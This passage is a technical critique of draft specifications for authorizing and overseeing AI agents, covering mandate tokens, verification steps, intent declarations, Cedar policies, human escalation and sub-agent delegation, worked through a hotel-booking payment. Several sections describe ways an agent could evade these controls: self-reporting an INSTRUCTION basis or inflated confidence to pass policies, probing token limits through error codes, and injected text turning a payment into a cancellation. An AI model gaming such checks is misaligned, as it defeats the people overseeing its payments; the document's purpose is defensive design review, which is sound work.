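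The agent's identifier appears twice, in `sub` and in `wid`, a claim taken from WIMSE. The audience, `aud`, is the fingerprint (shortened here) of the only enforcement component that may accept the token. *Kernel Identity and Attestation for Governing Enforcement Components* (Sato, 2026) defines this fingerprint as a hash of the component's public key. The `jti` identifies the token in logs and revocation lists. The two times are 10:00 and 10:10 UTC on 1 December 2026. `cnf` contains the agent's public key, for proof of possession.

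The booking's identifier and type come next. Sato's own booking type has eleven states, from INQUIRY to DISPUTED, none of which concerns payment. The object draft lets a company define a subtype that adds states to its parent's, and `example/paid-booking/1.0` stands for such a subtype.

Three claims limit what the agent may do and when. It may request only the actions in `cedar_actions`, and only while the booking is in one of the `permitted_states` and one of the `permitted_phases`. Phases are much broader than states. Every object starts in the ACTIVE phase and moves in one direction through operational completion, administrative closure and archiving to the erasure of its personal data. The lists of states and phases are optional, and a token without them is valid in every state and phase, so an issuer who forgets `permitted_states` issues a wider token than intended.

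The mission reference, also optional, points to a declaration of the larger job, such as arranging a whole trip. The agent sends a statement of intent with each request, and if the token has a mission reference, the statement must include the same one.

The consent claim records that the customer agreed to the use of personal data, for which purposes, under which law and until when. Sato requires the claim when the agent will handle personal data that by law needs consent. The customer appears only under a pseudonym, and the consent record stays in another system. The draft defines twelve purpose codes, most of which cover purposes found in ordinary privacy notices, such as marketing, analytics and transfers abroad. A customer who accepts a more unusual code, AI_AGENT_OPERATION, agrees that an agent may act in their name, with legal consequences, as well as process their data. The last field,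 `sub_agent_scope`, sets how much of this consent a sub-agent can inherit, which here is none.

### Zone A and Zone B

Sato calls an object's core record Zone A and its attachments Zone B. For MyAuberge's bookings, Zone A contains the current state, the booking reference, the operator, the supplier, the activity, the travel date and a policy version. Only the enforcement component may write to Zone A. Zone B holds all personal data, including identity documents, health declarations, insurance certificates and consent records.

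Attachments can be in any storage system. For each one, the booking has a signed index entry with the file's location and a hash of its contents when somebody attached it. The component recomputes the hash whenever an agent asks for the file, and must withhold the file if the hashes differ. An attacker who overwrites the passport scan in storage can make it unavailable but can't pass off a forgery as the original.

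The split lets a company delete personal data without losing the booking's history. Zone B is encrypted, so the component can erase it by destroying the keys while keeping Zone A and the log. Some traces of the customer remain, because the first log entry is kept and includes the human principal's identifier, which Sato describes as a persistent identifier for a natural person.

Permission to change a booking's state gives no access to its attachments. The token's `zone_b_read` flag lets an agent read them and `zone_b_write` lets it add new ones. Both are off unless the issuer turns them on. Cedar must also permit the read or the write, which are separate actions from those that change state. With the token above, agent a7 can open the passport scan if a Cedar policy permits it, but it can't attach a replacement. It could read the scan even if it had no right to pay.

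Each flag covers every attachment on the booking. A token that lets agent a7 read the passport scan also lets it read a health declaration, even though `data_categories` lists only identity documents, because no verification step compares that list with the file. Limiting the agent to the passport would require a Cedar policy that distinguishes between types of attachment. The verification steps don't check the two flags either. They cover requests to change state, and Sato provides no equivalent steps for requests to read or attach a file.

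### The thirteen steps

The component must perform these checks in order and refuse the request at the first failure:

| Step | Check | Code on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The audience matches this component | `MJWT_AUD_MISMATCH` |
| 2 | The header specifies EdDSA | `MJWT_ALG_INVALID` |
| 3 | The signature is valid under the issuer's key | `MJWT_SIGNATURE_INVALID` |
| 4 | The token has started and has not expired | `MJWT_NOT_YET_VALID` or `MJWT_EXPIRED` |
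| 5 | Nobody has revoked the token or one it came from | `MANDATE_REVOKED` |
| 6 | The object and its type match the request's target | `MJWT_SO_MISMATCH` or `MJWT_SO_TYPE_MISMATCH` |
| 7 | The human principal matches the one on the object | `MJWT_PRINCIPAL_MISMATCH` |
| 8 | The ceiling is at least the component's level | `MJWT_CEILING_INSUFFICIENT` |
| 9 | A sub-agent's token is no broader than its parent, which is still valid | `NARROWING_VIOLATION` |
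| 10 | The token lists the requested action | `MANDATE_SCOPE` |
| 11 | The token allows the object's current state and phase | `MJWT_STATE_RESTRICTED` or `MJWT_PHASE_RESTRICTED` |
| 12 | The mission matches the statement of intent | `MJWT_MISSION_REF_MISMATCH` |
| 13 | Consent exists, is current and covers the purpose, if the action needs it | `MJWT_CONSENT_ABSENT`, `MJWT_CONSENT_EXPIRED` or `MJWT_CONSENT_SCOPE_VIOLATION` |

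Step 2 guards against attacks that use unsigned tokens, which the JSON Web Token format allows and whose header gives the algorithm as "none". Sato cites a 2026 flaw in the pac4j-jwt library that scored the maximum 10.0 for severity. The library skipped its signature check when it received an unsigned token and accepted the contents, so attackers could write their own claims. With a Mandate JWT, they could have added actions or changed the human principal.

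The draft is inconsistent about the order of the first two steps. The component compares the audience first, to avoid processing tokens meant for other components and to avoid revealing through its timing whether their signatures are valid. But the security section requires the component to reject an unsigned token before it processes any claims, and the audience is a claim. Swapping the two steps so that the component checks the algorithm first would fix this with almost no extra work, since the algorithm is in the header.

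Step 7 shows that the identifier in the token matches the one on the booking, but not that it belongs to a real person entitled to give the order. Sato acknowledges this in a passage added in revision 04, which leaves the problem to some outside mechanism. Under the draft, a token is also invalid if a component issued it without a recorded human instruction, but none of the thirteen steps checks for that record, so the component that verifies the token relies on the issuer having followed the rules. Because each booking has a single human principal, step 7 also prevents a colleague covering for that person from issuing a token in their own name.

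At step 13, the component must first work out whether the action needs consent. That depends on whether a Cedar policy for the action tests a particular value in the context, so the component must know what the policies contain before it runs them. It also needs the purpose that applies to the action, "as declared in the Cedar policy". Cedar has no special place to declare a purpose. A builder could put it in an annotation, but the draft doesn't specify a format.

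If consent is missing or has expired, the component blocks the action while it asks a person, and refuses if nobody answers in time. It can still allow an action after consent has been withdrawn, because the token contains only the original expiry date. Sato recommends that systems which need live validation fetch the consent record at the start of a session. The `iat` claim in the draft's sample token works out to 25 May 2025, but the token records a consent given on 15 June 2026. This is probably a slip, but no step compares the two dates, so a component would have accepted the token more than a year before the customer consented.

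### A refused payment

Suppose agent a7 pays for booking 17 at 10:03, but the connection drops before it receives the confirmation. The agent retries at 10:04 with the same token.

The audience claim contains the component's fingerprint, and the header specifies EdDSA. The component verifies the signature with the key it has for `hp-58`. The token has six minutes left and nobody has revoked it. The booking's identifier and type match the target of the request, and `hp-58` is the principal on the booking. The component runs at level 2, so a ceiling of 2 is enough. The token has no parent, so step 9 doesn't apply. ProcessPayment is on the list of actions.

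At step 11, the component reads the booking's state from the latest entry in the booking's log. The object draft requires this because a cached copy could be out of date. The first payment moved the booking to PAYMENT_PROCESSED, but the token permits only PAYMENT_PENDING. The component refuses the request with `MJWT_STATE_RESTRICTED` and records the refusal in the log, without running steps 12 and 13 or calling Cedar.

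Cedar would also have refused this payment, but with an empty list of reasons. The token check returns a specific code, so a reader of the log can see that the state was wrong. The code identifies only the first failure, so a retry at 10:11 would stop at step 4 with `MJWT_EXPIRED` even though the state was also wrong. An attempt to pay for booking 18 with this token would stop at step 6.

The agent also receives the code, so an attacker steering the agent could use it to probe the token's limits. According to the IETF minutes, a participant at the Vienna meeting raised the same concern about another proposal with detailed error messages. The token draft advises reviewers to keep personal identifiers out of new codes, but doesn't discuss this kind of probing.

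### The ceiling

The `mandate_ceiling` claim concerns how well protected the enforcement component is. At level 1, the component is a library inside the application, which manages the signing keys itself. At level 2, it is a separate process with keys that the agent's code can't reach. At level 3, it runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose software other parties can verify remotely.

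A component refuses any token whose ceiling is lower than its own level:

| Token's ceiling | Level 1 component | Level 2 component | Level 3 component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| 2 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| 3 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The ceiling can therefore keep a token out of a well-protected component but never out of a poorly protected one. If a customer set the ceiling to 3 to restrict payments to protected hardware, step 8 would still let a level 1 library accept the token. The audience claim is more useful for this, because the issuer can choose a component whose level they know. Once the audience is fixed, a ceiling below that component's level makes the token useless, and any other ceiling has no effect.

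When an agent passes authority on, the sub-agent's token may not have a higher ceiling than its parent token. Oddly, this means that "narrowing" the ceiling from 3 to 1 leaves a token that only the least protected components will accept.

The abstract also mentions a "delegation ceiling". Sato writes that it prevents "mandate laundering", but the draft doesn't define that term. Despite its name, the claim doesn't count how many times agents pass authority along, and the security section confirms that the draft sets no maximum. It is also unrelated to the size or number of payments.

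### Proving possession of the key

Sato requires proof of possession, but none of the thirteen steps checks it, and there is no error code for failing it. A program that followed the list exactly would treat the mandate as a bearer token. Anyone who copied the token from a log at 10:02 could present it to the right component and pass every step until the booking was paid or the token expired.

The security section discusses in some detail how the audience check stops a stolen token from being used at a component other than the intended one, but it doesn't cover a thief who uses the token at the component it was issued for.

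Sato may have expected other WIMSE protocols to handle the proof. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* describes the group's Workload Proof Token, a second signed token that proves possession of a key and is tied to a single web request. The example in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2025) has its own audience, expiry time and identifier, and contains hashes of the tokens that accompany it. Agent a7 could sign a proof like this for each payment and include a hash of its Mandate JWT.

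The Mandate JWT draft doesn't cite the Workload Proof Token or specify another method, so two companies could both follow the rule and still be unable to check each other's proofs. The draft needs a fourteenth check, with a named method and its own denial code. It would fit best right after the signature check, which confirms that the public key in the token is genuine.

### How long, and how much

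The issuer chose the ten-minute lifetime of the booking 17 token. Every token must have an expiry time, but Sato sets no maximum, so a token valid for ten years would pass step 4. The sample token in the draft lasts 24 hours. The token draft's security section gives no advice on lifetimes, but the object draft recommends that a token restricted to certain states should last no longer than the object is expected to stay in them. This suits a payment that should take a few minutes, but is less helpful for a state such as IN_JOURNEY, which could last for weeks. It is also only a recommendation, so a component has no grounds to refuse a token that lasts longer.

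The token also has no field for the 250-euro limit. It lists the actions that an agent may request but can't attach conditions to them, so it can't specify an amount, a payee or a number of payments. In its section on related drafts, Sato's draft mentions a `session_limit` claim and claims that cap resources, but it never defines them. The JSON Web Token format permits extra claims, so an issuer could add one such as `max_amount`, but other companies' components would ignore it.

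The limit therefore has to come from Cedar, in a policy like `pay-pending`. That works for a company-wide rule, but the customer's signature then doesn't cover the amount. If the customer later disputes a payment of 240 euros, the token shows that they authorised agent a7 to pay for booking 17, but not that they agreed to pay up to 250. If another customer sets a limit of 100 euros, the company has to store that figure somewhere else and make sure the component passes it to Cedar.

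A company could partly support payment limits by defining separate actions, such as ProcessPaymentUpTo100 and ProcessPaymentUpTo250, with a Cedar policy to enforce each limit. The customer would then sign a token that lists one of these actions. This works with the existing claims if a few fixed limits are enough, but the meaning of each action still depends on a policy that the customer hasn't signed and that the company can change.

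## One payment under the SOOS drafts, from request to log

To pay for booking 17, agent a7 needs a valid Mandate JWT and must also give its reason for paying. The enforcement component then logs the reason, checks the token, looks for prohibitions and queries Cedar before any money moves.

Two more drafts describe this sequence. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) defines the explanation, called a declaration of intent. Revision 04, of 10 June 2026, contains a worked example of a payment and a set of sample policies. Twenty days later, in revision 05, Sato dropped both and changed some of the rules.

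*The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes the steps before and after each request. The component first sends the agent a package with the booking's current state and the agent's permissions. It also logs a hash of the package so an auditor can later tell what information the agent had. The agent may query which actions are open to it. It then submits one request and waits for the reply before submitting another. The declaration is supposed to repeat the package's hash, but neither revision of the intent draft has a field for it.

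### Declaring an intention to pay

A request consists of the token, the name of the action and the declaration. For a payment at 10:03, the declaration could look like this, again with invented values:

```
{
  "idp_id": "8c6b1f52-4d0e-4a7b-9f13-2e5d7a90c164",
  "session_id": "01a2310c-04e8-7b21-8d3f-6a7c10e9b245",
  "so_id": "01a22161-fe80-7000-8000-000000000017",
  "mandate_id": "01a2310c-0100-7c3e-9a41-5d0f6b2e8c17",
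  "mission_ref": "5f0c2a9e-3b7d-4e61-9c58-1a2b3c4d5e6f",
  "step_sequence": 1,
  "requested_action": "ProcessPayment",
  "declared_goal": {
    "goal_id": "b7e4d3a1-62c8-4f09-a5be-91d07c3f2e68",
    "description": "Settle the booking before the trip"
  },
  "reasoning_basis": {
    "type": "INFERENCE",
    "description": "The hotel has confirmed, so payment is due"
  },
  "confidence_level": 0.9,
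  "hem_urgency": "NONE",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:03:00Z"
}
```

The type INFERENCE means the agent judged from the context that it should pay. An agent following an order from a person or a more senior agent writes INSTRUCTION, and one trying again after a refusal writes RETRY_CONTINUATION and explains what has changed. The `hem_urgency` field records whether the agent thinks a person should decide first. HEM stands for Human Escalation Mechanism, the part of SOOS that suspends an agent's session until somebody answers. Simple agents may send a thin declaration, which leaves out the goal, the reasons and the confidence.

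The declaration has no field for the amount or the payee. A builder could put them in an optional `metadata` field, but the component must record that field without interpreting it. The intent draft and the object draft each list facts that the component has to give Cedar, but neither list includes the amount or the payee. Without them in the context, neither `pay-pending` nor `supplier-only` works, so the builder has to extend the drafts to run even this simple payment. The safest extension is for the component to work out the amount and payee itself from the booking and use the same two values for Cedar and the bank.

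The component first validates the declaration. The declaration must be complete, and its identifier must be new for this booking. The booking and token identifiers it contains must match those in the token. Its step number must be higher than the last one in the session, and its mission, if it gives one, must match the token's.

A component that applied the drafts literally would reject every declaration at this point. The object draft requires each booking's identifier to be a version 7 UUID, which begins with a timestamp, but the intent draft requires the same identifier to be a version 4 UUID, which is random. A builder would notice the conflict on the first test, so the system that Sato describes as operating at MyAuberge presumably ignores the version number.

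The rule about new identifiers also applies when an agent loses its connection and resends an identical request. The component refuses the copy with the code `IDP_DUPLICATE`. This confirms that the first request arrived, but the agent has to check the booking's state to find out whether the payment went through.

In revision 05, some agents must commit to an outcome before the session starts, such as booking 17 ending in PAYMENT_PROCESSED. They may also add a fallback. The component checks that the target state exists for this type of booking and signs the result. If the agent or its operator gives only an instruction in ordinary language, the component can derive the outcome from that text. Sato recognises that the text may contain injected instructions and relies mainly on the list of states to limit them. CANCELLED is also on the list, so an injection that turns "pay for the trip" into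 "cancel the trip" would pass the check, and only the person who must confirm the derived outcome could stop it.

### The log entry and the token checks

Once the declaration is valid, the component writes it to the booking's log in an entry called `IDP_SUBMITTED`, adds the time of receipt and signs the entry. It must do this before Cedar runs. The entry stays in the log whether or not the payment succeeds, so an agent can't replace its stated reason with a better one afterwards.

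The object draft sets the order of the access checks:

1. the thirteen token checks;
2. fixed prohibitions that apply everywhere;
3. prohibitions that apply in a particular jurisdiction;
4. the limits of a standing plan, such as a disaster response plan, if the request belongs to one;
5. the Cedar policies for this type of object.

A refusal at any stage ends the process. The component must log the declaration and check the token before the Cedar policy evaluation, but the drafts don't specify which of the two comes first, so either order would comply.

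The order matters because the log is permanent. If the component logs first, anyone who can reach it can forge a token and fill booking 17's log with signed entries, each with up to 1,500 characters of free text. The validation steps don't prevent this, because they compare the declaration with the unverified token. If the component checks the token first, the forger's declaration never reaches the log, but the component still records the token failure as a refusal, as the object draft requires.

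It is better for the component to read the declaration, then check the token, and only then write to the log. It needs the declaration for the twelfth token check, which compares the token's mission with the one in the declaration.

The ordinary payment of 240 euros passes all five stages. The component pays the hotel, moves the booking to PAYMENT_PROCESSED and writes three more entries. `STATE_TRANSITIONED` contains the old and new states, `ACTION_RESULT_RECORDED` links the result to the declaration, and `IDP_COMMITMENT_VERIFIED` records that the action carried out was the one declared.

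### How the token and the policy combine

The five stages reduce to a short rule:

```
Allowed  if  the token is valid for this request
        and  no prohibition applies
        and  Cedar returns Allow
Refused  otherwise
```

Because the conditions are joined by "and", neither the token nor the policy can extend what the other permits. If the company adds a Cedar rule that lets payment agents settle any booking up to 5,000 euros, agent a7 still can't settle booking 18, because its token doesn't cover that booking. If the customer signs a token for every booking they own, the agent still can't pay 900 euros while the Cedar limit is 250.

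The token can influence Cedar's answer, though, because the component copies the customer's consent from the token into the context. A policy that requires consent for some purpose may therefore allow a request with one token and deny it with another. This makes Cedar's answer only as reliable as the token, but it doesn't bypass the policy, because whoever wrote the policy chose to make consent a condition.

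The rule protects customers best when different parties control the token and the policy. If the customer signs the token and the company writes the policy, each can limit what the other allows. When the company's own enforcement component issues the token, as the token draft permits, the company controls both. The same component also evaluates both, so an attacker who takes it over can ignore them.

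The fifth stage has a fault that affects booking 17. The booking belongs to a subtype that adds payment states to an ordinary booking type, and each type has its own Cedar policies. The component has to evaluate the parent's policies first, and the subtype may not override a denial from them, so that the parent's prohibitions still apply to the subtype. But a parent type defined without payments has no permit for ProcessPayment, so its policies deny every payment and the subtype can't override the denial.

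The builder can fix this by giving Cedar both policy sets together. A forbid in the parent's set then still overrides any permit in the subtype's set, and a permit for payments in the subtype's set can take effect.

### Moving the token check to the front

Revision 02 of the object draft, dated 30 June 2026, put the token check last. According to the change notes in revision 03, dated 4 September, this contradicted the token draft, which requires all thirteen checks before Cedar runs. Sato found the problem during a security review and traced a test case with an invalid token signature through the old sequence. Cedar evaluated the request and returned a permit before the component checked the token and refused the request.

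The test request got the right answer, as it would have under either order. A payment must pass every check, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as the component runs every check on the same facts. Moving the token check therefore changes what happens before a refusal, but doesn't block any payment that the old order would have allowed.

The main benefit is that Cedar no longer relies on unverified claims. Under the old order, the consent details in the context could come from a forged token. A component that acted on Cedar's permit before the token was verified, for example by reserving money for the payment, could therefore have acted without real consent.

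Moving the token check earlier also improves the log and the reply. When Cedar denies a request, the component must send back a detailed explanation, including which actions the agent could take instead. With the token check last, a caller with a forged token could collect these explanations. The log would also record the forger's refused requests as policy denials, and the component counts denials to decide when an agent has tried too often. The definition of that count seems to include token failures, but a builder should leave them out even under the new order, because otherwise a stranger could use up agent a7's attempts.

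The effect on processing time is less clear. Checking an Ed25519 signature typically takes several times longer than a Cedar decision, so the old order may have been faster for requests that Cedar would refuse anyway. But fetching the booking and its related records for Cedar probably takes longer than either step, and the new order avoids that fetch when the signature is forged.

### Two payments at the same moment

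The booking can change after the component checks its state and before it writes the new one. Two copies of an agent, each with a valid token, could therefore both pay for booking 17 and send the hotel 480 euros.

The object draft treats this mainly as an attack on stale data. Someone with a token for PAYMENT_PENDING waits until the booking has left that state, then sends a request, hoping the component will check it against an old copy of the state. Reading the state from the end of the log prevents this, and Sato adds two defences against changes after that read.

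One is a "read lock" on the log, which the component must take before it reads the state and hold until it has committed or denied the request. In most databases, however, a read lock is shared. It blocks writers but allows any number of readers, so both copies of the agent could hold one and both see PAYMENT_PENDING. The component needs an exclusive lock, which makes the second request wait until the first has finished. By then the state is PAYMENT_PROCESSED, so the second request fails the token's state check.

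The other defence is in the log, where each entry contains the identifier of the entry before it. The component must reject a new entry that doesn't point to the current last one. If the state is read for both payments while entry 41 is the last, the first payment can be recorded as entry 42. The second payment's entry also points to 41, so the component rejects it.

This works only if the component records which entry was last when it read the state. If the code instead looked up the last entry just before saving, the second payment would point to entry 42 and go through. The check also produces false alarms, because a declaration logged for another request moves the end of the log too. The component then has to start again, which takes a little extra time but does no damage.

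For payments, a check at the moment of writing may come too late. If the component contacts the bank before finding that it can't save the new state, the payment has already been made. The lock prevents this, but it doesn't protect against a crash between the bank's confirmation and the log entry. After a restart, the booking would still be in PAYMENT_PENDING, and an agent could pay again.

According to Sato, a transition either completes fully or doesn't occur. A component can guarantee this for its own database, but not for a bank's. A builder could add a state such as PAYMENT_SUBMITTED and save it before contacting the bank, so that the booking is already taken when a second request arrives. The component could also send the bank a fixed reference for each payment. Many payment services use such references to recognise a repeated instruction and carry it out only once.

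### A payment refused, escalated and made

The worked example in revision 04 of the intent draft covers a payment that is too large for the agent to make alone. It gives no figures, so suppose that booking 17 costs 300 euros and the Cedar limit is still 250. The example produces nine log entries over three attempts:

| Entry | Attempt | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | `IDP_SUBMITTED` | The agent infers that it should pay and sees no need for a person |
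| 2 | First | `CEDAR_DENY_RECORDED` | Policy denial, with no earlier denials |
| 3 | First | `ACTION_RESULT_RECORDED` | Denied |
| 4 | Second | `IDP_SUBMITTED` | The agent refers to its first attempt and requires a person's approval |
| 5 | Second | `ACTION_RESULT_RECORDED` | Waiting for a person |
| 6 | Third | `IDP_SUBMITTED` | The agent states that a person has approved and gives INSTRUCTION as its basis |
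| 7 | Third | `STATE_TRANSITIONED` | PAYMENT_PENDING to PAYMENT_PROCESSED |
| 8 | Third | `ACTION_RESULT_RECORDED` | Permitted |
| 9 | Third | `IDP_COMMITMENT_VERIFIED` | The declared and executed actions match |

After the first attempt, the agent receives a code, a reason in plain language, a copy of its declaration and a list of the actions now open to it. The response also includes how often the component has denied this action in the session and whether the agent may ask for a person. This gives a well-behaved agent enough information to stop retrying and escalate.

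None of the nine entries records the person's decision. The only evidence of it is entry 6, which the agent wrote. Entry 5 must contain the identifier of an escalation event, but the example lists no such event. The object draft requires separate entries for the start and end of an escalation, so a complete log would have at least eleven entries. That draft also permits only fifteen event types, which include just one of the five in the table, `STATE_TRANSITIONED`. Someone would have to register the other four before a component could follow both drafts.

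The drafts give three accounts of what happens to the second attempt. Under the intent draft's rules, Cedar still evaluates a request that requires a person, but the component waits for the person whatever the result. In the example, the escalation comes before Cedar, so Cedar never runs. In the execution draft, Sato lets an agent's call for a person take effect only if Cedar returns a permit. Cedar would deny the 300-euro payment again, so the person would never hear about it. The first account seems the most useful, because the person can see which rule the payment would break.

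The person can approve the request, approve it with extra conditions, redirect the agent to something else, end the session or ask for more time. The drafts differ on what other agents may do to the booking in the meantime. Under the object draft, no agent may change it until the person decides. The execution draft suspends only the session that made the request and explicitly lets other agents keep working on the same object.

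Each version has a drawback. If everything stops, a person who is away holds up every agent working on the booking. If other agents continue, one of them may cancel the trip while the person is still considering the payment, and the approval then arrives for a cancelled booking. The lock described above doesn't determine which version applies, because the component must hold it until it commits or denies the request, and an escalated request is neither committed nor denied. To let other agents continue, the component has to release the lock and check the state again after the approval.

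In the execution draft, a session closes if its token expires before the agent reaches its goal. With a ten-minute token and a first attempt at 10:03, the person has less than seven minutes to answer. A builder could issue a longer token, which gives up some of the benefit of short lifetimes, or issue a new one after the approval. A new session also resets the agent's count of denials to zero.

Even a quick approval doesn't explain entry 7. The third attempt is still for 300 euros and Cedar's limit is still 250, so `pay-pending` denies it again. One of the draft's sample policies would allow the payment, because it permits any payment whose declaration gives INSTRUCTION as its basis. But the agent fills in the basis itself, so it could have written INSTRUCTION on the first attempt without asking anyone.

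The component should take the approval from its own record of the person's decision. If it adds the approved sum to the context, a separate policy can use it:

```
@id("pay-approved")
permit (
  principal in Team::"payment-agents",
  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  resource.state == "PAYMENT_PENDING" &&
  context has approved_amount &&
  context.amount <= context.approved_amount
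};
```

An approval of 300 euros then permits a payment of 300, not 900. The `supplier-only` policy still applies, so an agent can't use the approval to pay someone else.

### The sample policies

Several of the other samples in revision 04 don't match their comments. The comment on the INSTRUCTION policy is about requiring an instruction for high-value transitions, but the policy is a permit, and a Cedar permit can only add another way for a request to succeed. If a company used this policy alongside `pay-pending`, an agent could pay 900 euros by writing INSTRUCTION in its declaration, a payment that `pay-pending` alone would not permit. To require an instruction, the policy has to be a forbid with the instruction in an `unless` clause.

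Two samples contain faulty Cedar. One tests whether the mission reference is not `null`. Cedar has no null value, so the engine can't parse the policy. The engine also rejects null in the context data, although both the intent draft and the object draft describe some attributes as null when absent. The component should leave out a missing attribute, and the policy should test for it with `has`.

The other sample lets an agent close a booking if its confidence is at least 0.8, and compares the two decimals with `>=`. In Cedar, that operator works on whole numbers and on a few types for dates and times, but decimals have their own functions. The engine can parse this policy, but evaluating it causes a type error, so Cedar skips it and no agent can ever close a booking this way. The same mistake in a forbid would disable the prohibition. The corrected tests are:

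```
context.idp has mission_ref

context.idp.confidence_level.greaterThanOrEqual(decimal("0.8"))
```

Revision 05 changes the type of the confidence level from "decimal" to "number". Cedar has no general number type, so the component still has to convert the value to a decimal.

Thin declarations cause a subtler problem, because they lack some of the attributes that policies may read. In revision 04, Sato requires a policy to treat a missing attribute as if it made the condition false, "resulting in DENY". That outcome follows for a permit with a `when` clause, but not for every policy. Cedar's own rule, which is to skip the policy, gives different results again:

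| Policy with a missing attribute | If the condition counts as false | If Cedar skips the policy |
|---|---|---|
| `permit … when` | Doesn't permit | Doesn't permit |
| `permit … unless` | Permits | Doesn't permit |
| `forbid … when` | Doesn't forbid | Doesn't forbid |
| `forbid … unless` | Forbids | Doesn't forbid |

Suppose a company forbids payments when the agent's confidence is below 0.8. An agent that submits a thin declaration has no confidence level, so the forbid doesn't apply under either reading, and `pay-pending` lets the payment through. The agent avoids the rule by giving less information, which Sato wanted to prevent. Elsewhere in the same revision, the component records a default confidence of 0.5 for thin declarations. If it also passes that figure to Cedar, the forbid applies. A company can avoid the question by refusing thin declarations for payments, which the draft allows.

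Comments in three of the samples mention escalating or routing a request to a person, but the policies are ordinary `forbid` policies. Cedar can return only Allow or Deny, so it has no result for "ask someone". The execution draft describes one kind of escalation as a Cedar denial with `hem_required` set to true, but Cedar's response has no such field.

The component can supply the missing step. A policy writer could add an annotation such as `@escalate("true")` to a forbid, and the component could look for it among the policies that caused the denial. This would work for the 300-euro payment only if the company wrote the limit as a forbid, because a denial for lack of a permit comes with no policies to check. For cases where a person must always decide, the object draft has a simpler option, a flag on each transition in an object's state table.

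One of these samples also undermines the escalation it is meant to start. It forbids any action that the component has already denied three times in the session. On the fourth attempt, Cedar denies the request and the component calls a person, who approves it. When the agent retries in the same session, the count is still at least three, so the forbid applies again. A forbid overrides any permit, so the approval has no effect. The forbid needs an exception for requests that the component has recorded as approved.

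In the execution draft, Sato added a limit that doesn't depend on a Cedar policy. After five denials in a row, or a different number if the object's type sets one, the component stops accepting requests from the session and notifies a person. That person can set a new goal, switch to the fallback the agent declared in advance, start a full escalation, or close the session.

### What a declaration proves

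The agent writes the declaration, so the signed copy in the log proves only that the agent submitted that text at that time. Sato acknowledges that a compromised agent may misstate its reasons, but argues that the declaration is useful because it can be compared with what happened afterwards.

The component makes this comparison automatically after each change, but it compares only the names of the actions, not the goal or the reasons. If agent a7 declares ProcessPayment and the component carries out ProcessPayment, the two match, even if the component paid 2,400 euros instead of 240 or paid the attacker instead of the hotel.

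It is also unclear how an honest component could find a mismatch. The agent names the action in both the request and the declaration, and the component carries out the one in the request. Comparing the two names before calling Cedar would reveal any difference in time to refuse the payment. The intent draft requires the names to match but doesn't make this comparison a separate validation step. A mismatch found after the payment would more likely indicate a bug in the component, which is useful to know but is little evidence of whether the agent was honest.

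In revision 04, a mismatch suspends the session until a person looks at it. Sato reduced this to a warning in revision 05 and added a category for partial matches, such as a declaration of `atp:booking:*` followed by the action `atp:booking:confirm`. Revision 05's security section requires the component to reject declarations with such wildcards, so this example could not occur.

The confidence level is even weaker evidence. Agent a7 writes 0.9 because its language model produced that figure, and the component cannot check it when the request arrives. An agent misled by a planted instruction may still report full confidence.

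Revision 05 makes the confidence figure easier to game. When Cedar denies a request, the component must now tell the agent which fields of its declaration would have led to a permit if their values had been different. The draft's example mentions a required confidence of 0.75 or above, so an agent that declared 0.6 can declare 0.75 next time. The security section, however, forbids the component from revealing policy thresholds in this guidance, which rules out that example. If Cedar denied the request because the amount was 900 euros, changing the declaration would not help.

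Sato tries to catch exaggeration by comparing confidence with results over at least ten declarations. The component should issue a warning when more than 40% of an agent's high-confidence requests end in a denial or an escalation. But the formula in the log entry divides all denials and escalations by the number of high-confidence requests. Suppose an agent makes two requests with a confidence of 0.9, both successful, and eight with a confidence of 0.5, one of which Cedar denies. The formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, so the component issues a warning even though every high-confidence request succeeded.

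Even a corrected formula would measure the wrong thing for payments, because it would count a request as justified if the component allowed it. If the policies didn't check the payee, an agent that confidently sent ten payments to the wrong account would appear perfectly calibrated.

Revision 05 forbids builders from granting extra privileges on declared confidence alone, as the sample policy for closing bookings did. A company can still safely use declared confidence to add a check, by sending a payment to a person for review when the agent reports low confidence. An agent that overstates its confidence gains nothing beyond what its token and the other policies already allow.

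## Passing narrower authority to sub-agents, and taking it back

Before agent a7 pays for booking 17, it might start a helper to check that the name on the passport scan matches the one on the hotel's confirmation. The helper only needs to read these two documents. If a7 shared its own token and private key, the helper could also pay, and instructions planted in the confirmation could make it do so. The helper should therefore have narrower authority than a7.

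The SOOS drafts, Attenuating Authorization Tokens, and a demonstration by Phil Windley differ in who creates that authority. In SOOS, the enforcement component issues a second token. In Attenuating Authorization Tokens, a7 writes and signs the second token itself. Windley's demonstration uses no token, only a stored record that Cedar policies read.

### A child token from the enforcement component

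Sato calls a token issued on a person's authority a root mandate, and a token derived from another token a child mandate. To issue a child for the helper, the component checks that a7's token is valid and compares the requested token with it. The component then signs the child with its own key and records it in the booking's log. The child contains the helper's public key, the identifier of a7's token and the same human principal.

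The child may be no broader than its parent in seven respects:

| Respect | Rule for the child | Agent a7 | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The same object | Booking 17 | Booking 17 |
| Actions | A subset of the parent's | ProcessPayment | None |
| States | A subset, if the child lists any | PAYMENT_PENDING | PAYMENT_PENDING |
| Phases | A subset, if the child lists any | ACTIVE | ACTIVE |
| Expiry | No later | 10:10 | 10:06 |
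| Ceiling | No higher | 2 | 2 |
| Consent | No freer to pass on | RESTRICT | NONE |

The helper's list of actions can be empty because the `zone_b_read` flag covers the passport scan.

The consent rule uses the `sub_agent_scope` claim. INHERIT passes on all of the customer's consent, RESTRICT passes on only some purposes or data categories, and NONE passes on nothing. The token shown earlier for a7 had NONE, which would bar any helper from the passport scan, so the customer has to sign a new token with RESTRICT. The helper's own scope is NONE, so it cannot pass the consent any further.

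Sato defines a child mandate as a "strict subset" of its parent in every respect, but the child must cover the same object as its parent, so it can't be strictly smaller in that respect. The draft's sample child also keeps its parent's ceiling and phases. The workable reading is that each of the child's limits must be equal to or tighter than the parent's.

### Why narrowing at each step is enough

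A token permits a request only if the request meets all of the token's limits. If each limit in a child token is at least as tight as the parent's, the parent would also have permitted any request the child permits.

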